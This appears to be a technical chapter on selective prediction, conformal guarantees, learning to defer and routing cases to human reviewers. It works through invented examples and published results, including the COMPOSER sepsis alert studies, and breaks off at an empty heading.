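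Using a single value of *d* assumes that every review costs the same and is equally useful, although a reviewer may do no better than the system on some of the cases where it abstains. It is also hard to choose *d*. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver. It is easier to agree on an acceptable error rate than on a penalty for such a handover, so they start from a target error rate and try to answer as many cases as possible within it.

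### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

selective risk = wrong answers given / all answers given

In this invented example, a system has scored ten cases whose correct answers are known. The table lists them from most to least confident. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that case's score, so that the system answers that case and all those above it.

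| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.81 | right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.74 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.66 | right | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.58 | wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 0.51 | right | 100% | 3 | 30% |

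Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The curve does not always rise steadily. Here, the confident error at 0.92 raises the risk to 25%, and the next two right answers lower it again. If the target is at most 20%, the best threshold is 0.81, with six cases answered. A designer who lowered the threshold one case at a time and stopped at the first result above 20% would have the system answer only three.

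The area under the curve is the average of the ten risks, about 0.18. It would be 0.06 if all three errors were at the bottom of the ranking, and a random ranking would average 0.30. An error at the top counts in all ten rows and adds 0.29 to the area, while one at the bottom counts only in the last row and adds 0.01. The measure therefore gives the most weight to confident errors, which suits selective alerting because reviewers are least likely to see them.

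### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

The threshold of 0.81 let through one error in six answers, but six answers are too few to establish much. To find out how bad the true error rate could be, one can look for the rate *b* at which so few errors would be a rare stroke of luck. For *k* errors in *m* answers, *b* solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(*m*, *j*) · *b*ʲ · (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* of the *m* answers. The left side is the chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer when the true rate is *b*, and δ is the risk of being misled that the designer accepts. With one error in six answers and a δ of 5%, *b* is about 58%. Even without a single error, the designer would need 299 answered cases to put the limit below 1%.

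This limit applies to a threshold fixed in advance. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best result is more likely to pick a lucky one. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for this with a search that tries only a few:

1. Sort a set of labelled cases by confidence and put the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors above the threshold and calculate the limit *b*.
3. If *b* is below the target, lower the threshold so that the system answers more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
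4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

With 5,000 cases, this takes 13 steps. Each step uses δ/13 instead of δ, so the chance that any of the 13 limits is too low stays below δ.

The method was tested on image classifiers, with a δ of 0.1%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the network was wrong on about 6% of all images. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those it answered. On harder tasks, the same kind of network answered a much smaller share of images, even with a target of 2%: 21% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 23% for ImageNet, which has a thousand.

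However, the published limits seem too low. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the labelled set contained about 31 errors in 3,900 answers, and Geifman and El-Yaniv report a limit of 0.99%. The formula gives about 1.3% for those counts when δ is 0.1%, and about 1.5% when that δ is divided by 13. The result on separate test images supports the choice of threshold, but a designer who needs the stated guarantee should recalculate the limit.

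### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, split conformal prediction. For example, if a model assigns chest X-rays to one of five diagnoses and the hospital accepts an error rate α of 10%, the set will contain the right diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%.

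1. The hospital sets aside *n* = 999 X-rays with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Each calibration case gets a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. The score is near 0 if the model was confidently right and near 1 if it was confidently wrong.
3. The cut-off is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores run from smallest to largest. Here that is 1,000 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 900th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.85.
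4. For a new X-ray, the system keeps every diagnosis whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives pneumonia 70%, fluid around the lung 20% and the other three diagnoses 10% between them, the set contains pneumonia and fluid.

If the new X-ray comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This proof doesn't require a good model, though a good model produces smaller sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the sets would then be large and useless.

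Papers on conformal prediction call the 90% "coverage", meaning the share of prediction sets that contain the true answer, not the share of cases a system answers.

A simple way to abstain is to answer only when the set contains a single diagnosis. But the 90% coverage is an average over all sets, and it can be lower among those with one diagnosis. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 new X-rays have one diagnosis in their set. About 100 of the 1,000 sets omit the correct diagnosis, and if all 100 are among the 600, the error rate on answered cases is about 17%. A hospital that wants to limit selective risk should use a method that targets it directly, such as Geifman and El-Yaniv's.

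### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. With 999 calibration cases, the rate for any particular cut-off usually lies between 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, it can easily be 85%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's limit is stricter in this respect because it is meant to hold for the specific threshold the designer uses, except with probability δ.

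The average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 90% of cases are routine and their sets contain the truth 95% of the time, while the other 10% are unusual and their sets contain it only 45% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets for unusual cases miss the truth more than half the time. As with confidence scores, a hospital can calibrate separately for each group, but it cannot do the same for each patient. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee useful sets for every individual case without assumptions about the data.

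In the same example, if the share of unusual cases grows from 10% to 30%, the average drops to 80% and the error rate doubles, even though the model, the cut-off and the calculation are unchanged. The formal condition is that old and new cases are exchangeable, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains to mean that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes that, in practice, the calibration scores must be representative of those in actual use. A hospital that buys a model with a cut-off calibrated elsewhere cannot be sure of this, and neither can a company whose customers start to ask about a new product.

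### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that abstention helped least in the groups where a model was weakest, even though one might expect the model to be least confident there. The study used five datasets of photos, X-rays and text. In each dataset, some feature usually accompanied the right answer without determining it, and accuracy was lowest in the groups where the feature did not accompany the right answer.

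Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. In MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, halving the share of cases answered raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. In CelebA, a set of photos labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the models abstained more. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

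The X-ray dataset shows how this can happen. The task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube, and will confidently miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need a diagnosis because nobody has treated them yet. Suppose the model is right about 50 of 100 such patients and wrong about 50, but only 10 of the right answers are above the confidence threshold, compared with 30 of the wrong ones. Abstaining below the threshold then lowers accuracy on the answered cases in this group from 50% to 25%.

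More generally, whether abstention raises or lowers accuracy within the group depends on how confidence is distributed over right and wrong answers. In a simple case, confidence is counted as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, and the resulting values form a bell curve. Abstention then raises accuracy if the model was right more than half the time before abstaining, and lowers it otherwise.

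Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions across the groups at random. The groups with the lowest accuracy would have done better under the random version, so the disparity is partly due to which cases the model abstains on. A reviewer who receives only the abstentions will not see the confident errors that cause it.

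Training the models to be about equally accurate in all groups before any abstention largely solved the problem in these experiments, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group. This training requires a group label for each training example. A hospital may be able to label which X-rays show chest tubes, but only after someone has noticed that the tubes matter.

### Training language models to abstain

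The methods described so far add a threshold to a trained model. Several papers from 2026 instead present training methods that help a language model better distinguish the questions it should answer from those it should leave unanswered.

Luo and colleagues, whose training objective is the area under the risk–coverage curve, reward each right answer and penalise each wrong one by the weight its confidence rank carries in that area. Sounding confident therefore pays on a right answer and costs most on a wrong one. They compared the method with ordinary training for correctness and with the calibration training of Damani and colleagues, using Qwen2.5-7B and the HotpotQA questions:

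| Training for | Area under curve | ECE | Accuracy on the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| Calibration | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% |
| Selection | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% |

The model trained for selection was better at picking which questions to answer than the one trained for calibration, but it was worse calibrated. Its stated confidence should therefore be recalibrated before it is used in Chow's rule.

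This approach was far from practical in a test on medical exam questions. The models were right on 57% to 59% of all questions, and Luo and colleagues wanted them to get at least 75% of the answered questions right. They chose each model's threshold on 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 others. The model trained for selection answered 3.0% of the new questions and got 78.9% of those right. The model trained for calibration answered 1.4% and got 72.2% of those right, below the target. No threshold reached 75% for the model trained for correctness.

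The 3.0% is only 38 questions, and the model got 8 of them wrong. The formula above therefore gives an error limit of about 35% at a δ of 5%, so the test doesn't establish that the model meets the 25% target. These are small models, and a stronger one could answer more questions at the same error rate.

A simpler approach, used in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), is to reward the model for answering "I don't know". The paper finds that changing the size of the reward shifts the balance between accuracy and made-up answers. The size of the reward works like the cost *d*. If the reward is too large, the model can earn it by refusing questions it could have answered.

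Other work focuses on questions that have no good answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or lack a necessary detail. *TIAR* (2026) trains models to abstain on such questions and tests them on six categories. It compares methods by F1, a score out of 100 that combines sensitivity and precision. An older method called R-Tuning scored 91.7 for recognising questions whose answer is unknown but 56.0 for those with a false premise. A method that does well on one kind of unanswerable question evidently may not do as well on another. None of the six categories covers ordinary questions that the model gets wrong.

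*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to refuse and then either ask a clarifying question or name the missing information. A reviewer who is told that the question doesn't state the patient's weight can look it up, much as a plant operator can follow the prescribed response to an alarm.

### Sepsis models before and after abstention

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis risk model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, on their own patients. According to Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, the model performed substantially worse than Epic had reported and raised far too many false alerts. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, give external results for the version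 in use at the time as a sensitivity of 33% and an alert precision of 12%.

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, can decline to make a prediction. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed it to reduce false alerts from unfamiliar patients and incomplete data. Every hour, it passes each patient's data through three modules:

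- **Weighting and compression.** The first module shrinks old measurements towards the average, with a rate of decay that it learns for each variable. At the starting value of that rate, a day-old measurement keeps 54% of its weight. The module then compresses the data into a shorter list of numbers.
- **Familiarity check.** The second module compares this list with two stored collections of earlier examples, one septic and one not. For each collection, it works out what share of the stored examples are at least as unusual as the new one. If the share is 5% or less for both, it labels the case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction.
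- **Prediction.** For the remaining cases, a neural network calculates a risk score between 0 and 1, and a score above the threshold raises an alert.

The familiarity check uses the ranking argument from conformal prediction but gives no guarantee about the predictions that follow. The 5% setting also doesn't determine the share of indeterminate cases. If the stored examples were a random sample of patients, the check should set aside at most about 5% of similar patients. It sets aside many more because the developers selected examples with suitable levels of missing data and prediction error.

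The study covered 515,720 patients in the intensive care units and emergency departments of two American hospital systems. Across more than six million hourly windows, COMPOSER labelled about 20% of non-septic windows and 8% of septic windows indeterminate. In the typical cohort, about 1% of septic patients had all of their septic hours labelled indeterminate. COMPOSER thus abstained mainly on non-septic hours, where this can prevent false alerts.

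For external validation, the researchers trained the model at one hospital system and tested it at the other. They compared it with a plain neural network that used the same number of inputs:

| | Intensive care | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per 100 patient-hours, baseline | 29.6 | 17.2 |
| False alerts per 100 patient-hours, COMPOSER | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reduction | 86% | 78% |
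| Alert precision, baseline | 23.0% | 13.0% |
| Alert precision, COMPOSER | 24.3% | 13.4% |

The small change in precision is hard to reconcile with the large drop in false alerts. Sepsis accounted for about 3% of patient-hours in this intensive care cohort, so the baseline could raise at most about 3 true alerts per 100 hours, alongside its 29.6 false ones. That limits its precision to about 9%, so the published figures must contain an error or count alerts in different ways. COMPOSER improved precision considerably if the false-alert rates are right, but a nurse answering an alert would hardly notice a difference if the precision figures are right.

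The baseline lacked both abstention and the weighting of old measurements, so some of the reduction may have come from better predictions on ordinary patients rather than from abstention.

At the hospital system where COMPOSER was developed, it raised 78% fewer false alerts than Epic's model in intensive care and had higher precision (35.5% compared with 31.2%). In the emergency department, the two had similar false-alert rates, but Epic's model had higher precision (35.9% compared with 20.8%).

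Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate result. They suggest dividing these cases by risk score and amount of missing data, so that staff might order more laboratory tests for a patient with many missing values. Without such a step, the system abstains but doesn't defer the case to anyone, and an indeterminate patient may look the same to a nurse as a low-risk one.

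### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

In December 2022, the university's two emergency departments began showing nurses COMPOSER's alerts. A nurse who opened an at-risk patient's chart saw the alert and the main reasons for it, and could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. The departments had prepared for about six months, with training for nurses and a silent trial in which doctors reviewed the model's outputs before anyone acted on them.

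Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from the two years before the system was introduced with 1,152 from the five months after. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses left only 5.9% of alerts without a reply and said they would notify a doctor for more than half. Their responses stayed steady over the five months, with no sign of alert fatigue, but fatigue was unlikely at fewer than two alerts per nurse a month.

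After the alerts were launched, 9.5% of septic patients died in hospital. A statistical model that adjusted for trends, seasons and patients' characteristics predicted 11.4% without the alerts. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to 22 fewer deaths. The actual rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. After the launch, 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended early treatments, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

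The study was not randomised, and the training and extra attention to sepsis may have helped regardless of the model. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues also did not examine patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics after a false alert. The study could not isolate the effect of abstention, because the hospitals used the same version of the system for every patient in the second period.

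### Consulting a language model near the threshold

The 2025 version, COMPOSER-LLM, adds a second check for uncertain predictions. A risk score of 0.75 or more raises an alert as before, and a score below 0.5 raises none. For scores in between, a language model extracts signs and symptoms from the patient's clinical notes, which the original model doesn't use. A separate calculation then uses them to rank possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis. In these cases, the system raises an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five diagnoses and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection.

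Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues ran the system live in the two emergency departments and analysed 754 visits from May and June 2024, of which 139 involved sepsis:

| | COMPOSER | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Alert precision | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alerts per 100 patient-hours | 3.4 | 0.86 |

In a department with 20 occupied beds, false alerts would fall from about 16 a day to 4. The original model raised alerts at scores of 0.6 and above. The language model can cancel alerts between 0.6 and 0.75 but can also add some between 0.5 and 0.6, so sensitivity could stay the same. An earlier test on 1,746 visits gave similar results. In that test, a language model using only the notes to look for sepsis had a sensitivity of only 34.4%, so the gain came from combining the notes with the original model's score.

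Two of the researchers reviewed the charts of 50 patients with false alerts and agreed that 31 had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Many of the false alerts may therefore have been useful, though reviewers outside the team might have found fewer suspected infections. About 18% of the visits in the live test involved sepsis, and precision would be lower if a department applied the system to patients with a lower rate of sepsis. The study measured the accuracy of the alerts but did not examine whether more patients survived.

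## Choosing which cases to send to reviewers

A review helps only if the reviewer is likely to do better than the system on that case. Sending reviewers the outputs with the lowest confidence doesn't account for what the reviewers can do. If a model has low confidence in its answer about Portuguese inheritance law and the reviewer knows even less about the subject, the review takes time and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

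### The value of a review

The value of reviewing a case depends on the following quantities:

- *p*: the chance that the model's output is wrong
- *r*: the chance that the reviewer corrects the output if it is wrong
- *h*: the chance that the reviewer spoils the output if it is right
- *L*: the cost of an error
- *c*: the cost of the review

Without a review, the expected loss is *p·L*. With a review, the final output is wrong if the reviewer fails to correct an error, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *r*), or spoils a right answer, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)*h*. Subtracting the loss with review from the loss without it leaves *p·r·L* − (1 − *p*)·*h·L*. The system should therefore send the case if

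*p·r·L* − (1 − *p*)·*h·L* > *c*

For a perfect reviewer, with *r* = 1 and *h* = 0, this reduces to Chow's rule. Otherwise, the chance of an error has to be higher before a review is worthwhile. Solving for *p* gives

*p* > (*h* + *c*/*L*) / (*r* + *h*)

If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, a case is worth sending to a perfect reviewer when the AI's chance of being wrong is above 5%. That threshold rises to about 12% for a reviewer who corrects 80% of errors but changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones.

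The rule can also rank cases differently from a ranking by the model's confidence. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being wrong about an obscure legal question and a 15% chance of having copied a figure wrongly from an invoice. The reviewer would correct 10% of the legal errors and 90% of the copying errors, and would wrongly change 5% of correct answers of either kind. Leaving out the cost of the review, reviewing the legal answer would avoid an average of 0.40 × 0.10 − 0.60 × 0.05, or 0.01 errors. Reviewing the invoice would avoid 0.15 × 0.90 − 0.85 × 0.05, or about 0.09. A system that sends the least confident answers first would put the legal question ahead of the invoice, although reviewing the invoice would avoid about nine times as many errors.

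In the running example of 10,000 outputs a day, the 1,210 alerts contain 240 of the 300 errors. Suppose that the 400 most suspicious cases contain 150 errors and that reviewers make 5% of the right answers they review wrong. If they review only these 400 cases, they correct 80% of the errors in them. If they try to review all 1,210, they have to hurry, so they correct only 50%.

| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Share corrected | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net reduction in errors |
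|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 150 | 80% | 120 | 12.5 | 107.5 |
| 1,210, in haste | 240 | 50% | 120 | 48.5 | 71.5 |
| 1,210, with enough staff | 240 | 80% | 192 | 48.5 | 143.5 |

The hurried reviewers correct as many errors as reviewers who see only the first 400 cases, but they spoil nearly four times as many right answers. The additional 810 cases are worth reviewing on their own, since even hurried reviewers correct 45 errors there and spoil 36 right answers. But hurrying also means they correct 45 fewer errors among the first 400 cases. Reviewing everything is better only if reviewers still correct more than 65% of the errors. Haste would probably also make them spoil more right answers, and if they spoiled 10% of them, the net reduction in errors would be only 23.

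A company can estimate *r* and *h* by giving reviewers past cases whose right answers it knows. It should do this separately for different kinds of cases, since a reviewer may be good at checking invoices but poor at law. It should estimate *h* especially carefully because right answers outnumber errors in most review queues. Among the 1,210 alerts, reviewers spoil about ten more answers for each additional percentage point of *h*.

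### Fixed budgets and queues

Reviewers' hours are usually fixed in the short term, and the company pays for them whether or not they are used, so each review uses time that could go to another. The system should rank cases by the value of reviewing them per minute and send them in that order until the time runs out. A three-minute review that avoids 0.09 errors on average should come before a ten-minute review that avoids 0.20, because it avoids more errors per minute. If reviewing the next case has negative value, reviewers should spend any remaining time checking the earlier cases more thoroughly.

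This ranking is easy if reviewers check the whole day's output in the evening. If customers are waiting for answers, the system has to decide on each case before seeing later ones, so it can use a threshold based on recent data. If reviewers can check 500 of every 10,000 outputs, the system would send them any case whose value exceeds that of 95% of last week's cases. The number of alerts will still vary, and a new product or a failing database could double it within an hour.

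A threshold that fills all the available time leads to long waits, because cases arrive unevenly. Queueing theory has a simple formula for one reviewer when cases arrive at random and review times vary widely:

average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average review time

where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With three-minute reviews, the average wait is 12 minutes at 80% and 57 minutes at 95%. Raising the reviewer's workload from 80% to 95% therefore yields 19% more reviews but makes each case wait nearly five times as long. A review that comes after the customer has acted on the answer may be worth nothing, so the value of a case should also reflect the chance of reaching it in time.

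Reviewers should normally take the most valuable case next, even if others have waited longer. The least valuable cases may then never be reviewed, so the designer should set a time limit and decide what happens when it expires. For example, the system could release a restaurant recommendation without review but withhold a drug dose recommendation.

The same decision arises when capacity changes. If a reviewer can handle 128 cases a day, a team of four can handle 512. If two of them are ill and the system still sends 512 cases, either the backlog grows by 256 a day or the remaining reviewers rush. It is better to raise the threshold until the system sends about 256 cases, and to have it abstain on the remaining cases where an error would be serious.

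### Learning to defer

A system can also learn from data which cases to pass to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this learning to defer and illustrated it with a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so ordinary abstention would pass them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer anyway. It should also defer some cases that it usually gets right if the doctor gets them right more often.

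Madras and colleagues train the system to minimise the total loss of the model and the person together:

Σ [(1 − *s*) · model's loss + *s* · person's loss]

where *s* is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it doesn't. Training for ordinary abstention replaces the person's loss with a constant. It is therefore a special case of learning to defer, in which the person is equally good at every case.

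Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a version for questions with any number of possible answers. Each training example needs the input, the right answer and the expert's answer. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

This agrees with the review-value rule when reviews cost nothing. The model is right with probability 1 − *p*. The expert is right with probability *p·r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*), which is higher than the model's exactly when *p·r* exceeds (1 − *p*)·*h*.

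To learn the rule, Mozannar and Sontag add one output, "defer", to a classifier's usual list of classes. If *q* stands for the resulting softmax probabilities, training minimises

−log *q*(right answer) − [expert was right] · log *q*(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. If the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, and training pushes the network towards the right answer. If the expert was right, the network can also reduce the loss by giving more probability to "defer".

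With enough data and a flexible enough network, the network's output for each class approaches the class's true probability divided by 1 + *e*, and its output for "defer" approaches *e*/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the expert's chance of being right. Suppose an X-ray has a 60% chance of showing pneumonia, 30% of showing fluid and 10% of showing neither, and the expert has an 80% chance of being right. The outputs are 33% for pneumonia, 17% for fluid, 6% for neither and 44% for "defer", so the system defers. If the expert had only a 50% chance of being right, "defer" would get 33% and pneumonia 40%, so the system would answer.

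A simpler method trains one model to answer and another to predict when the expert is right, then compares their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the answering model wastes capacity on cases the expert will handle. If an expert is always right about one group of cases, a small model does better if it ignores that group and specialises in the others. In 200 simulated trials with simple linear models, training the answering model and the deferral rule together raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the simpler method. The advantage appeared only when the researchers set the answering model to ignore examples the expert had got right.

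Another experiment used CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who knew five of its ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and the simpler method reached 62.3%. With the full training set and experts of varying skill, joint training's average advantage was only about one percentage point.

A test based on real people's labels shows a drawback that is easy to miss. Fifty crowd workers had labelled each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the researchers drew from these labels to simulate an average annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time.

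| | Accuracy of model and annotator together | Share answered by the model | Model's accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |
| Comparing confidence | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |

Joint training was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than comparing confidence, but it sent the annotator 48% of the images instead of 21%. Its training objective penalized errors but not the use of the annotator's time, so nothing in it discouraged sending more images. Comparing confidence saved most of the annotator's time and was about as accurate as having the annotator label every image.

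Deferral can also increase unfairness. Mozannar and Sontag tested ways to detect offensive tweets and measured how much more often each wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for a simulated expert designed to be fair, but 45 when the system chose between them by comparing their confidence. A company therefore needs to measure the fairness of the combined system, which can be unfair even when the reviewers are fair.

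The training labels are expensive because an expert must answer cases whose correct answers are already known. In the annotator experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for 5,000 training images and used a separate model to predict where the annotator would err on 50,000 others. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes asking only some of the experts about each training example. This lowers the cost of training but does not limit how many cases reviewers receive later.

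### When the reviewers change

A learned deferral rule reflects the reviewers whose answers were in its training data. Suppose a model is right on about 70% of one type of case and the reviewer on about 90%. Deferring 100 of these cases to the reviewer avoids about 20 errors. If a new reviewer who is right only 60% of the time takes over, the same rule adds about 10 errors per 100 deferred cases until someone retrains it.

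The same reviewer can also improve with practice, tire during a shift, or answer differently after seeing the model's suggestion. The method of Madras and colleagues treats the person as a fixed black box. Shi and colleagues criticise standard learning to defer for this assumption, because the help a system gives people affects how well they judge.

Madras and colleagues suggest training the rule for choosing cases on decisions from many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes. The rule then depends less on any one person, but it can't use an individual reviewer's strengths. The accuracy a team loses when its staff change depends on how much the reviewers differ.

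A system can avoid some retraining by keeping its information about reviewers separate from the model. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) accepts the model's answer if it is the only one in the conformal prediction set. Otherwise, it picks a reviewer based on which answers each reviewer has confused in the past. Adding a reviewer only requires having them answer some cases whose correct answers are known. However, the decision to defer depends only on the model's uncertainty, so this system would still send the difficult melanomas to a doctor who is worse at them than the model.

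### Sharing cases among a team

When there are several reviewers, sending each case to the one who is best at it may not work, because that person may run out of time. In an invented example, Ana and Ben can each take one more case. On case A, Ana would avoid an expected loss of €90 and Ben €80. On case B, Ana would avoid €70 and Ben €20. Giving case A to Ana and case B to Ben avoids €110 in total, while giving case A to Ben and case B to Ana avoids €150.

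Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address this problem for fraud detection. They train a model to predict how likely each analyst is to err on each case. Training requires only one analyst's answer per example. An optimisation program then assigns all the cases together to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's capacity. Missed fraud and false accusations can have different costs. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods, though real analysts would also vary from day to day.

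The deferral rule can be wrong about whether the AI or the reviewer will do better, and it may be especially unreliable for unusual cases. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the rule return both "defer" and "don't defer" as plausible options when it is uncertain. The paper reports safer decisions on tasks that include image classification and hate speech detection. When the rule returns both options, a company could have two people judge the case, although this would take more of the review budget.

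### When human and AI judgements complement each other

All of these methods depend on cases that the person gets right and the model gets wrong. Shi and colleagues call the share of such cases the opportunity, and they call the share that the model gets right and the person gets wrong the risk. A perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever the person or the model has one, would have an accuracy equal to the model's accuracy plus the opportunity. Its gain over the more accurate of the two would equal the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

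The possible gain from sending cases to a person depends on how accurate the person and the model are and how much their errors overlap. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the person is right and the model wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, so a perfect router would reach 96% accuracy. If they fail on exactly the same cases, it would reach only 80%. Hard cases are often hard for both, so the true figure usually lies in between.

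Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, examine what happens when a person combines the two judgements. If the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree, the combination is more accurate than either source only under two conditions. Decisions that follow the person against the AI must be right more often than wrong, and so must decisions that follow the AI against the person. Campagner and colleagues checked this in seven medical studies, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided:

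| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Rightly kept own answer against the AI | Wrongly kept own answer against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
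| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone only in the last three studies, where the clinicians were at least as good as the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute the other results to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

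The counts from the four unsuccessful studies suggest another explanation, that clinicians deferred to the AI too little rather than too much. In each study, they kept at least 84% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they also kept more than half of their wrong answers when the AI was right. In the study of knee scans, they kept 238 of 284 such wrong answers. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The X-ray study used only 12 images, so its large gain may not be typical.

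People may also be unsure how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who makes a numerical forecast, sees an AI's forecast, and knows only that the AI's forecasts are related to the truth by at least some minimum amount. If the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's, there is a way of combining the forecasts that is sure to improve accuracy on average. If the errors are positively correlated, such a guarantee exists only when

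γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is error)

where γ is the greatest possible covariance between the two sources' errors and δ is the lowest possible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. The more errors the two share, the better the AI or the worse the person has to be. Someone who knew exactly how the AI performed could benefit from any new information in its forecasts, which is a reason to measure a model on known cases before deciding how to use it.

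Byun and Wilder found that the correlation between people's errors and those of a language model was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 for predictions about 43 social science experiments. Some of the correlation on ForecastBench is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Asking the model to take a contrarian view made the correlation negative for the social science experiments, but most other prompts had little effect.

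### People and models on 3,957 safety questions

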